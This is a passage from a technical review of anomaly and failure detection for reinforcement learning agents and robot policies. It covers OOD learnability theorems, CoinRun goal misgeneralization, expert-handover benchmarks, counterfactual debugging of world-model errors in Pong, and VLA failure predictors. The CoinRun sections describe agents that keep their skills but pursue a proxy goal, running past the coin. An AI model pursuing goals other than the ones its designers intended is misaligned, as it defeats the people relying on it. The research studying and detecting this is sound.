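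The theorems concern the worst case. A detector can still be useful for the faults a robot actually encounters, even though someone could construct a fault that defeats it.

### Letting the amount of data vary

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtain more positive results by relaxing one of Fang and colleagues' requirements, uniform learnability. It requires that, for a given accuracy and confidence, one sample size suffice for every distribution. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still finish and reach the desired accuracy, but it may need more data for some distributions than for others.

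If every anomaly is more than a known distance τ from all normal data, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm never misses one. It accepts everything within τ of a training example, where no anomaly can lie, and rejects the rest. False alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the normal region, and an engineer can measure their rate on fresh normal data to decide when to stop collecting examples.

For example, if a robot's normal positions are spread evenly along a corridor and τ is one metre, each recorded position covers at most two metres. Covering 95 per cent of a 1,000-metre corridor therefore takes at least 475 positions, and a corridor twice as long takes at least 950. Any fixed number of positions is too small for some corridor, so detection is not uniformly learnable unless the length has a known limit. It is non-uniformly learnable because the algorithm can keep collecting data for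 as long as it needs.

The results depend on what the algorithm's designer knows about the data:

| Assumption | Sample size may vary | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous data do not overlap | not learnable | not learnable |
| They are more than a known distance apart | learnable | learnable if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth | learnable | learnable if the normal region has a known maximum size |
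| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | not learnable in two or more dimensions | not learnable in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the normal data have a density | learnable | not learnable in two or more dimensions |

Smooth here means Hölder continuous, so the density can change by at most a known amount over a given distance. This allows detection even when anomalies come very close to normal data, because few anomalies can lie that close. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so an algorithm can safely accept everything between its examples. That fails if most normal data lie on the edge of a circle, since straight lines between those points pass through the inside. Requiring a density rules this out, because the edge of a convex region then has zero probability.

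Garov and Chaudhuri also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would suffice if the class contained a perfect detector. Their counterexample uses detectors that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. The class has a VC dimension of 1, but no algorithm can tell from normal data which number to reject. For non-overlapping data in general, they prove that no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every case, where α is now the share of anomalies. If 10 per cent of the test data are anomalous, this bound is 9 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent error of a detector that never raises an alarm.

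### From independent examples to trajectories

The total variation bound holds unchanged for dependent steps, because P and Q can be distributions of whole recordings. The impossibility theorems also apply, because an algorithm that worked for every kind of trajectory would have to work when the steps are independent, which the theorems show is impossible.

The positive theorems in both papers assume independent training examples, and neither paper proves them for consecutive steps of a trajectory. Fifty runs of 1,000 steps contain 50,000 transitions but only 50 independent runs. An engineer could apply the theorems by treating each run as one example, but a 500-step LunarLander run with eight readings per step would then be a single point with 4,000 coordinates. The detector would also need the complete run, so it could not be used to stop the craft partway through a run.

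The guarantee against missed anomalies in Garov and Chaudhuri's result does not need independence. If every anomalous transition is more than τ from every normal one, a detector that accepts only transitions within τ of a recorded normal one cannot miss an anomaly, however the engineer collected the recordings. Only false alarms depend on how well the recordings cover normal behaviour. The engineer can limit those separately by calibrating on whole runs, but raising the threshold above τ would give up the guarantee against misses.

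Choosing τ is difficult without knowing the faults. The minor faults in Haider and colleagues' work changed values such as a robot's mass by about 1 per cent, which alters a single transition only slightly. A guarantee against missing such faults would require a very small τ. The accepted regions around the recorded transitions would then cover little of the robot's normal behaviour, and most new transitions would raise an alarm until the engineer had recorded far more data.

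## Failures in familiar-looking situations: CoinRun and asking for help

A policy can fail even when nothing has broken and every movement has its usual effect. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of one such failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible, like a walking robot that falls over on ice. They consider goal misgeneralization potentially more dangerous, because an incapable agent causes only accidents, while a capable one can steer itself into arbitrarily bad situations.

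Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still made its way competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

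Running right and getting the coin earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor either goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the real one, and a direction is probably easier to learn than the appearance of a coin. To find out what this agent had learned, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through. They also examined the critic, a network that estimates future reward and helps to train the policy. Its estimate was highest near the end of the level, and across 950 images, the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it.

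The average return can hide this failure, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50 per cent.

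### What a detector could notice

Moving the coin does not change the game's physics, so a dynamics model such as PEDM, which checks whether each action has its usual effect, would have almost nothing to detect.

The agent's behaviour doesn't look suspicious either. Langosco and colleagues built a small grid world and calculated, from a trajectory alone, the probability that it came from an agent pursuing some goal. The probability was 0.9999 both for a policy that found the goal wherever it was and for one that went to the goal's old location, but 0.07 for a policy that had lost its skills. The same calculation can estimate which goal an agent is pursuing, but someone still has to know whether that goal is the right one.

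The images do change, since a coin in the middle of a level never appeared in training, so the total variation bound would allow a very good image-based detector. But the change is small. A 4 × 4 pixel coin covers 0.4 per cent of a 64 × 64 pixel image. A world model might make a brief error when the coin scrolls into view and then predict its movement across the screen accurately, though none of these studies tested a world model.

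A much clearer oddity occurs at the right-hand wall, where the level ended with a reward in training. When the coin is elsewhere, the level continues, and Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping against the wall indefinitely with the coin behind it. Domberg and Schildbach's reward error would probably rise there, but only if the agent still received a reward signal. Even if it did rise, the agent would already have passed the coin.

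### Help that comes too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could use its own uncertainty to ask for help in time. They trained a weak agent with the coin at the far right and an expert agent with randomly placed coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and when it asked for help, the expert chose its action for one step.

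Trinh and colleagues tried five signals from the weak agent's action distribution, the probabilities it gives to the possible actions. Two are the probability of the most likely action and the probability of the action the agent chose. Another two are the logits for those actions, which are the network's raw scores before it converts them into probabilities. The fifth is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. They set the thresholds for each signal at percentiles of its values in training. For example, if the threshold is the 20th percentile of the highest probability, the agent asks for help whenever it is less confident than it was on 80 per cent of training steps.

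All five signals gave higher returns than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. Each run earns either 10 or 0, so a higher average return means that the agent got the coin in more levels. Trinh and colleagues compared the methods at equal request rates, rather than penalizing each request, because the cost of an expert's time varies so much between applications.

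However, the agent mostly asked for help at the wrong moment. It seldom asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, and it made most of its requests at the right-hand wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became uncertain there because the level had not ended as usual. A late request can still help in CoinRun because the agent can turn round and fetch the coin, but a robot that has thrown away the wrong box may not be able to get it back.

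When the threshold for a signal was set at the pth percentile of its training values, the agent asked for help on very nearly p per cent of steps in the changed levels. The same threshold flags p per cent of normal steps, so the detection rate was about equal to the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.5. This comparison is only approximate, because the expert's actions affect where the agent goes. But over a whole run, the agent was about as confident with the coin in the wrong place as it had been in training.

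Trinh and colleagues then tried a separate anomaly detector, Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). It trains a neural network φ to map normal inputs x as close as possible to a central point c, so that they fit inside a small sphere. The anomaly score is the distance from the centre:

A(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖

One version of the detector received the raw image, and the other received the policy's features, which are the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. The last layer computes the action from these features. Trinh and colleagues expected the detector to give high scores as soon as a misplaced coin appeared. The version with features did clearly better than the five confidence signals, and the version with images did only slightly better.

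An agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as either version of Deep SVDD and significantly better than the confidence signals. Trinh and colleagues think this is because random requests also come early in a level, before the agent has made a mistake. Suppose the agent is within reach of the coin for ten steps and asks on 20 per cent of all steps. Random requests give an 89 per cent chance that the expert chooses at least one of those ten actions, while requests made only at the wall give no chance. Deep SVDD with the policy's features also spread its requests over the whole level, but they were unrelated to the appearance of the coin. Its advantage over the confidence signals is therefore weak evidence that it detected anything relevant.

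### Nineteen tasks with an expert on call

A moved coin is a single, rather extreme case. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared similar signals on 19 tasks. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, is named after the problem of when to yield control and when to request it back. At each step, a rule decides whether a weak agent, the novice, or an expert chooses the action. The rule has to work without any contact with the expert during training. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) call this variant of the problem YRC-0 in *YRC-Bench*, the journal version of the study.

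| Group of tasks | Number | Novice's training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, simple grid worlds | 3 | small grids | larger grids |
| Procgen, video games | 11 | easy levels | hard levels |
| CLIPort, a robot arm that follows written instructions | 5 | familiar objects and colours | new ones |

CoinRun is one of the Procgen games, but this benchmark makes its levels harder and does not move the coin to an unexpected place. It therefore mostly tests whether an agent hands over control when it lacks the skill for a task. A lack of skill should be easier to detect than a wrong goal.

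Danesh and colleagues penalize the agent for using the expert's help, which Trinh and colleagues do not. Each step the expert takes reduces the agent's return by α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. An agent that always relies on the expert therefore keeps about half of the expert's return when α is 0.5 and nothing when α is 1. The final score combines the returns for several values of α because users will differ in how much they value an expert's time.

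The confidence rules use the highest logit, the highest probability, the margin between the two highest probabilities, the entropy, or the energy, which is computed from all the logits. Deep SVDD can take as input the observation, the novice's features, its action probabilities, or any combination. For comparison, Danesh and colleagues trained an oracle by reinforcement learning on the test tasks themselves, with the real expert present. The oracle shows how much better a handover rule could be, though nobody could use it in practice.

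To set the thresholds without using the test tasks, Danesh and colleagues simulated the test on the training tasks. A half-trained copy of the novice stood in for the novice, and the fully trained novice stood in for the expert. They chose the threshold that gave the best result in this simulation. For the simulation to be realistic, the half-trained copy has to be roughly as bad at the training tasks as the real novice will be at the test tasks, so somebody has to know in advance how badly the novice will do. They call this a minimal and reasonable assumption, and they left out tasks for which they could not produce a suitable copy. However, the method still relies on knowledge of the coming change, which assumption E is supposed to rule out.

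No method came first on more than three of the 19 tasks. Methods that used the rehearsal came first on 14. On the other five, the best choice was a fixed rule, such as always asking, never asking or tossing a coin at every step. Asking at random with a tuned probability also beat more sophisticated methods on several tasks.

The confidence rules did significantly better than Deep SVDD on ten tasks, mainly in Procgen and CLIPort. An implementation mistake may partly explain this. In the main text, the novice asks for help when an observation lies far from the centre of the sphere, but in the appendix it asks when the anomaly score is below the threshold. If the code follows the appendix, the novice asks for help in the most familiar situations.

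The gap to the oracle varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Comparison with the oracle |
|---|---|
| DoorKey (MiniGrid) | the highest-logit rule matched it |
| LavaGap (MiniGrid) | the margin rule and one version of Deep SVDD came close |
| Climber (Procgen) | the confidence rules showed no significant difference |
| Packing pairs of objects (CLIPort) | even its weakest version was 14% better (0.83 against 0.73) |
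| Separating piles (CLIPort) | at least 21% better |
| Assembling kits (CLIPort) | at least 31% better |
| Putting blocks in a bowl (CLIPort) | at least 35% better |
| Stacking a pyramid (CLIPort) | at least 40% better |

LavaGap may suit these signals because falling into the lava is fatal, which, according to Danesh and colleagues, creates a sharp boundary between confident and uncertain actions. There is no such boundary when a robot arm has to place an unfamiliar object.

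Danesh and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test made little difference, except on CoinRun and one other game. Replacing the whole rule with the oracle's neural network improved results substantially on ten tasks. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding when to hand over to the expert. That is plausible, but the oracle had also practised on the test tasks with the expert. Its lead therefore reflects both a more flexible rule and knowledge of the task, and the experiment does not separate the two.

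### What the policy's features leave out

Trinh and colleagues trained two similar oracles for CoinRun with the moved coin, one that received the image and one that received the weak agent's features. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The oracle with images asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The oracle with features asked on 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. The oracle with features asked mainly near ledges, where the expert could decide how far to jump. The coin often lay on a ledge in these levels, so an oracle could succeed this way without any information about the coin.

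Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Two other results support this. The critic's estimates in Langosco and colleagues' experiment hardly depended on the coin. On 15 of the 19 tasks in YRC-Bench, the oracle did better when its input included the observation than when it had only the novice's features or action probabilities. But the ledge strategy doesn't prove that the features contain no information about the coin, because an oracle that already does well without that information may not learn to use it. Langosco and colleagues also found that the critic's output was somewhat sensitive to the coin's pixels, though at least as sensitive to those of the end wall. Training a classifier to tell from the features alone whether a coin is in view would be a more direct test.

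If a trace exists, some detectors would be better than others at finding it. MDX, the current form of the detector that Zhang and colleagues tested on Atari games in 2021, measures Mahalanobis distance in the policy's features. For each action, it computes the average μ of the normal feature vectors and their covariance Σ, which records how the features vary together. The squared distance of a new feature vector f from that average is

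M² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Suppose that one feature, u, rises when a coin is in view, and another, v, rises when the end wall is in view. Both are in standard deviations from their averages. In training the coin and the wall almost always appear together, so let the correlation between u and v be 0.99. The formula then becomes

M² = (u² − 2 × 0.99uv + v²) / (1 − 0.99²).

When the coin and the wall are both in view, with u = v = 1, the result is about 1. When the coin appears without the wall, with u = 1 and v = −1, the result is 200, although neither value is unusual by itself. MDX could therefore detect the moved coin easily if the policy had a feature for the coin, but not if it had a feature only for the wall, because moving the coin wouldn't change that feature.

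Even a score of 200 would show only that the scene is unusual, not that the agent has the wrong goal. A policy that had learned to go for the coin would need features that represent it, so a coin in an unusual place could trigger an alarm even while that policy went to it. The policy that runs past the coin could have a normal score. A detector that uses the policy's features therefore tends to have the least information about the things the policy has wrongly learned to ignore.

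Müller and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2022 and called it the generalization-detection dilemma. Many methods for making agents more robust teach them to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task, but an agent that has learned the wrong objective may ignore information that matters. MDX's early Atari tests could hardly have revealed the problem, because noise and pictures from another game alter the whole image, and an adversarial attack, which uses the agent's own network to find harmful changes, alters the pixels that network responds to. The published version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024), adds tests on classic control tasks and driving. It also adds conformal thresholds, but these cannot restore information that the features lack.

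Which assumption fails depends on the detector's input. If the input is only the policy's features or action probabilities, and these do not represent the coin, assumption A fails because the change does not appear in the data. If the input is the image, assumption A holds, but assumption C can still fail. Deep SVDD received images that showed the misplaced coin, yet asking for help based on its scores worked no better than asking at random. In Zollicoffer and colleagues' grid world, by contrast, unfamiliar but harmless views raised alarms.

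### Varied training and a second hypothesis

The features may lack the coin only because the policy did not need to represent it in the training levels. There is good evidence for this from Langosco and colleagues, whose agent ignored the coin much less often in the test when they had placed it at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. They used PPO throughout, so the improvement counts against the suggestion by Trinh and colleagues, who also used PPO, that the algorithm is at fault because it fails to capture whatever is not immediately relevant to the reward.

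The amount of variation an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also collected coins placed elsewhere. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

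Deliberately changing the situation can also expose a wrong goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes testing whether an agent intended an outcome by checking whether it would behave differently if that outcome were already guaranteed. An agent trained with the coin at the far right runs to the end of the level even when it is certain to get the coin, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with varied coin positions no longer heads for the end when the coin is directly in front of it.

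Both the varied training and the test of intention work because somebody already suspects that the coin's position matters. An engineer who suspects this has task knowledge, and may do better to retrain the policy than to build a detector. Varying everything that could matter would work without anyone knowing what to suspect, but it is hardly possible for a robot in the real world.

Armstrong and colleagues needed less foresight because their proprietary algorithm, ACE, uses new data without rewards to look for different goals that fit the old rewards equally well. ACE produced two hypotheses about the reward from the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels with randomly placed coins. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end, and the other to getting the coin. A detector could in principle raise an alarm wherever the best action under one hypothesis differs from the best action under the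 other. It would respond to uncertainty about the goal, which none of the other scores measures, but only after the agent had explored the changed levels.

The data could not show which hypothesis was correct, so Armstrong and colleagues had a person choose between two pictures, one typical of each. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. A version that pursued both goals at once, without a human choice, got it in 65.42 per cent, and the original agent got it in 59.13 per cent.

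## Surprises that do no harm: blackouts in Pong

The CoinRun agent went wrong in levels that looked almost normal. An agent can also encounter something very unusual and lose nothing by it. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which unexpected events in a recorded run lowered the agent's return.

Their main example is a game of Pong that lasts about 1,860 steps. A trained agent gets the full score of 21 in the normal game. Li and colleagues blacked out the screen at 15 steps, as if a camera had briefly lost its connection, and the score fell to 15. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1311, caused the loss. The first did not affect the score until about step 600, when the agent lost a point. The agent made up for most of the others within a few paddle moves, including those at steps 472 and 483, shortly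 before the first harmful one. (An appendix puts the loss in this game at three points instead of six, but names the same two steps.)

A monitor that compares predicted images with real ones would presumably react to all 15 blackouts. It would be an excellent anomaly detector, because every alarm would correspond to a real fault. But if it were meant to warn of lost points, 13 of its 15 alarms would be false. Li and colleagues did not run such a monitor on the blackouts, though they point out that all 15 corrupt the image in the same way, so the size of the error cannot show which ones matter.

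### Rerunning the game without a blackout

The method compares the recorded game with what would have happened if the world model had been right at certain steps. In the Pong example, the unmodified game serves as the world model, so its only errors are the missing blackouts. To test a set of steps, the program reruns the game from the start:

1. At a step outside the set, it copies the recorded action, reward and next state.
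2. At a step in the set, the policy chooses an action and the world model generates the reward and the next state, so there is no blackout.
3. If the rerun reaches a state that differs from the recorded one, the policy and the world model also generate the steps that follow, unless the rerun happens to return to the recorded state.

Let v(Z) be the number of points that the agent gains when the program corrects the set of steps Z. (Li and colleagues use the opposite sign.) The gain from correcting one step can depend on which others the program has also corrected, so the method needs a rule for dividing the total between them. It uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The rule considers every order in which the program could correct the steps, and averages the extra gain that each step brings:

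φ(t) = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [v(Z ∪ {t}) − v(Z)], summed over all sets Z that do not contain t

T is the number of steps, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the steps in which exactly those in Z come before t. The values add up to the total gain, and a step that never changes the return gets zero. Li, Lee and Bareinboim had used the same formula in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) to divide the credit for a reward among an agent's actions.

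In a made-up game, the agent loses four points because of an early blackout, A, and two because of a later one, B. If a rerun without A never returns to the recorded states, the world model generates the rest of the game, so B doesn't occur either.

| Steps corrected | Blackouts left in the rerun | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| none | A and B | 0 |
| A | none | 6 |
| B | A | 2 |
| A and B | none | 6 |

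If the program corrects A first, it recovers all six lost points, and correcting B then adds nothing. If it corrects B first, it recovers two points, and correcting A then recovers the other four. The averages are φ(A) = (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and φ(B) = (0 + 2)/2 = 1. These values add up to the six lost points, but A's value includes some of the loss due to B because of the rule for reruns that leave the recording. This may be one reason step 536 got a higher value than step 1311 in the real example.

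### Eleven rounds of halving

With 1,860 steps there are 2¹⁸⁶⁰ possible sets, far too many to rerun, so Li and colleagues start with large blocks of steps. The first round splits the game into halves and treats each half as a single player. This takes four reruns: with neither half corrected, only the first, only the second, and both. The program then discards any block whose value is practically zero, splits the remaining blocks in two and repeats the calculation.

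Each half of the Pong game contains one harmful blackout, so the search keeps both halves after the first round. Each later round has at most four blocks, which take at most 2⁴ = 16 reruns. The blocks shrink to single steps after 11 rounds, because the game has 1,860 steps and 2¹¹ = 2,048 is the first power of two above that. The search therefore needs at most 4 + 10 × 16 = 164 reruns, with 4 for the first round and up to 16 for each of the other ten. Li and colleagues report 156.

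Halving saves so much work only if few steps are harmful. Each extra surviving block adds two blocks to the next round, which multiplies the number of reruns by four. The effects within a block must also not cancel out. If one blackout lost the agent a point and another in the same block won one, the program could discard the block and miss both. Li and colleagues expect this to be rare, since the world model's errors usually harm a policy optimized for it.

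### Coins, wind and a million steps

Li and colleagues also tested the method on two modified versions of CoinRun and on a small MiniGrid room. In the first, the agent lost ten points for collecting a coin instead of gaining ten, but the images stayed the same, so a monitor that received only images would have had nothing to detect. In the second, wind often pushed the agent to the left when it jumped. In MiniGrid, they subtracted a small penalty from the reward at one, two or five random steps. The last column shows how well the same Shapley calculation worked without halving, when it estimated the values from randomly chosen sets of steps.

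| Test | Longest recording, steps | Reruns with halving | Without halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, blackouts | about 1,860 | 28–156 | failed on the two longest recordings |
| CoinRun, harmful coins | 1,000 | 28–136 | failed from 500 steps |
| CoinRun, wind | 1,000 | 40–276 | 2 of 10 attempts succeeded at 1,000 steps |
| MiniGrid, penalties | 1,000,000 | 28–16,916 | at most 1 of 10 attempts succeeded at 5,000 steps |

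With halving, the method explained the entire loss in every test. In Pong, this result is partly built into the evaluation, because Li and colleagues removed blackouts in the order their method ranked them until the score recovered, then let the competing methods remove the same number. The number of removals is more informative. Removing one or two blackouts was always enough, although 10 or 20 were scheduled in each recording. Similarly, wind disturbed ten jumps in a 1,000-step run, and correcting two of them restored the full return. The MiniGrid test does not share the problem with the Pong evaluation, because the experimenters chose the harmful steps themselves, and the method found exactly those.

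### Large errors and the errors that matter

The most relevant comparison for a monitor is with prediction error. Li and colleagues made this comparison with two learned world models, Diamond on Pong and LeWM on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. Both models tended to predict better outcomes than the agent achieved. This time the program inserted real transitions into the imagined run, starting with the highest-ranked, until the model predicted the real outcome. The table gives the average number of insertions needed. Each insertion was a single step in Pong and a block of five actions in the cube task, where each run had only ten blocks.

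| Ranking | Pong, 14 runs | Cube, 45 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, steps that close the gap first | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| Shapley value, largest effects first | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Error in the predicted image | 6.0 | not available |
| Error in the predicted hidden state | 7.3 | 6.4 |

Li and colleagues' main comparison uses the better Shapley ranking for each model, 2.7 for Pong and 5.2 for the cube. Even so, only the advantage over hidden-state error on Pong was statistically significant (p = 0.003). The advantage over image error on Pong could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and the advantage on the cube task was borderline (p = 0.065). The ranking that had worked best in Pong did worse than prediction error on the cube task. On average, then, prediction error was a poorer guide to the steps that mattered, though it still had some use.

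In individual cases, the size of a prediction error can differ widely from its effect on driving, though Li and colleagues chose these cases by hand. In one, a driving program waits at a red light. The world model that generates its camera images turned the light green within two seconds, and the car drove 5.85 metres instead of 0.10. Inserting the real images for a single stretch of 0.8 seconds kept the car waiting. That stretch had the third-lowest prediction error of the nine, because the model kept the light red as long as it started from real images. The stretch with the largest error came three seconds after the generated light had turned green.

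In another case, a simulated humanoid tried to get up from the floor and fell backwards, but in the world model it stood up. The four largest prediction errors, up to 250 millimetres, occurred around the fall, but correcting them closed only 3 per cent of the gap in return. The two stretches that Li and colleagues blame came slightly earlier and had errors of only 16 and 14 millimetres, ranking 25th and 28th of 94.

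This matters less for a monitor, which has to warn of trouble but doesn't have to identify the cause. An alarm triggered by the 250-millimetre error would have been justified, because the robot was falling. But it would probably have come too late to help much, and the small errors before it would have been hard to distinguish from normal ones.

### What the score leaves out

Li and colleagues call their method a diagnostic for use after a failure, and mention using it during operation only as future work. It needs the complete recording, including the rewards, and a world model that can continue from the recorded states. It also needs many reruns, an average of 4,371 for each 100-step run with Diamond, whereas prediction error takes one prediction per step. A live monitor doesn't have the steps that come after the current one. Even Domberg and Schildbach's reward error would not connect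 the blackout at step 536 with a point lost 64 steps later, because it forecasts only 16 steps ahead.

The answer also applies to only one task, because the method measures harm by that task's reward. If the agent's job were to report the ball's position at every step, all 15 blackouts would probably reduce its reward. The answer depends on the situation too. In a 300-step recording, a single blackout caused the loss. When Li and colleagues repeated it at the same step from 29 other starting positions, it caused a loss of points in only 15 of them.

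Assumption D, that a high anomaly score means the task is at risk, therefore fails for the blackouts, and better prediction cannot fix this. Two black screens can give the same anomaly score even though only one makes the agent lose points, so no threshold on that score can separate them. Whether a blackout does harm depends on things like the position of the ball and whether the policy can recover in time. Domberg and Schildbach had already cautioned that their monitor detects abnormal situations without interpreting them.

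The score still helps narrow the search. Both harmful blackouts were among the 15 surprises, so a monitor that flagged all of them would have left an engineer 15 steps to check instead of 1,860. The engineer could then try to rank the surprises by how much each one changes the critic's estimate of future reward. The ranking would need no hand-written knowledge of the task, so it could be part of a level 2 method. But the critic learns from one task's rewards, so the ranking would not carry over to an unseen task.

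### Ignoring the surprise and carrying on

An agent can keep acting after an alarm. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, the follow-up to the KL bound, Zollicoffer and colleagues use surprise to decide which inputs the agent should ignore.

The program looks for the least surprising combination of sensors by measuring the surprise from each sensor alone, then switching the sensors off one by one, starting with the most surprising. For seven sensors, this takes about 14 measurements, instead of the 127 needed to try every combination. A missing sensor would itself raise the surprise measured with an ordinary world model, so Zollicoffer and colleagues hide randomly chosen sensors during training.

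With a single camera, the program rejects any image whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations from the normal average. The agent then acts on the state its world model predicts. When an acceptable image arrives, the program adjusts the model's internal history to match it, because uncorrected predictions drift.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested both versions in a driving simulator, CARLA, with corruptions such as glare, random noise and blocked parts of the image. When up to five sensors failed, the ordinary DreamerV3 agent's score often fell to around zero or below, while the agent that chose its sensors lost much less. Delayed images lowered the scores of all the methods. With one camera, corrupting a larger share of the images generally did more damage than making each corruption stronger. The researchers also applied the single-camera method to Cosmos, a world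 model that generates video. When they corrupted 75 per cent of the input video, rejecting bad frames raised an overall quality score from 0.755 to 0.810, but that score measures how good the video looks, not how well an agent acts.

One comparison bears directly on whether a detector should know the fault in advance. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an image classifier on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise, and used either the classifier or the KL surprise to decide which images to reject. The table gives the driving scores on a four-lane road with 75 per cent of the images corrupted:

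| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked parts of the image | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Random changes in brightness or contrast | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did much better on the noise it had learned to recognize and on blocked images, but very badly on the other three corruptions. Surprise gave a positive score in every case. The scores varied widely, with margins from ±131 to ±634, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Overall, the results still favour a specialized detector when the type of corruption is known in advance, and surprise otherwise.

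Assumption D can matter less if the agent responds to an alarm by ignoring the input, because a false alarm then does little harm. In Pong, an agent could reject each black image and use its world model's prediction of the ball's position for one step. This would probably help with the two harmful blackouts and make little difference at the other 13, so nobody would need to know which blackouts were harmful. An emergency stop at every blackout would interrupt the game 13 times unnecessarily. Stopping can also cause harm. Domberg and Schildbach's drone recovered by itself after the blow from the broomstick, but it would have fallen if the alarm had cut its motors.

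However, ignoring surprising inputs is safe only if the inputs are wrong. A pedestrian who steps into the road is also surprising, and a program that looks for the least surprising combination of sensors could switch off the ones that show the pedestrian. Zollicoffer and colleagues let engineers mark some sensors as required, but choosing them takes knowledge of the task. When the dynamics change, the world model is wrong even though the sensors are right, so an agent that rejected its observations under stronger gravity would rely on faulty predictions. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested disguised and hidden enemies only briefly, in the survival game Crafter, and describe these tests as outside their main scope.

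They suggest that an agent with a failed sensor could switch to a cautious policy, such as pulling over. A car needs a reasonable estimate of its surroundings to pull over safely, so ignoring corrupted images for a few seconds might allow it to stop without causing an accident.

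## Detectors trained on some robot tasks and tested on others

A direct test of level 4 trains a detector on some tasks and runs it, unchanged, on others. Such tests exist mainly for robots that handle objects, and most of these robots' policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. An imitation policy has no reward signal, so a person or a simulator must judge whether each run succeeded, and there is usually no critic or world model for a detector to use. One imitation policy often performs many tasks, so its detector receives the same kind of data on each. The agents for Cartpole and HalfCheetah, by contrast, have different sensors and separate networks, so a detector fitted to one cannot run on data from the other. Success across one policy's tasks is therefore only weak evidence that a detector could move between separately trained reinforcement learning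 agents.

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as “put the carrot on the plate”, and output the robot's next movements. Developers take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations.

The detectors for VLAs mostly predict failure rather than flag anomalies. Their AUROC is calculated over whole runs, so it is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one.

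### A failure zone in the policy's features

In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) report that VLAs typically succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks, but in only 30 to 60 per cent at unfamiliar ones. They argue that ordinary anomaly detectors do not suit VLAs, because a detector trained only on successful runs of known tasks could flag a new task for being new, even when the robot performs it well.

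Gu and colleagues looked for signs of failure inside the policy instead. They recorded the features in the last layer of a VLA called π0-FAST while it performed ten simulated tasks, and plotted them on a two-dimensional map. The mapping method had no information about which runs failed, yet the features from failing runs gathered in one region, which they call the failure zone, whatever the task. In one run, the features stayed outside this zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved in.

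The zone partly reflects how this policy fails. Its commands tended to become unstable and send the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view, so failures on different tasks looked alike. When another VLA, OpenVLA, failed, it mostly froze or shook in place, and its failures formed many small clusters. On a real robot with more varied tasks, the map showed no clear separation between success and failure.

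The detector, also called SAFE, is a small network g that converts the features e at each step into a number. The sigmoid function σ squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1, and the detector adds up the results:

sₜ = Σ σ(g(eᵢ)), summed over i = 1, …, t

Training pushes the total up towards t in failed runs and down towards zero in successful ones. Each run needs only one label, success or failure, so nobody has to mark when a failed run went wrong. A second version uses a recurrent network, and both take less than a millisecond per step.

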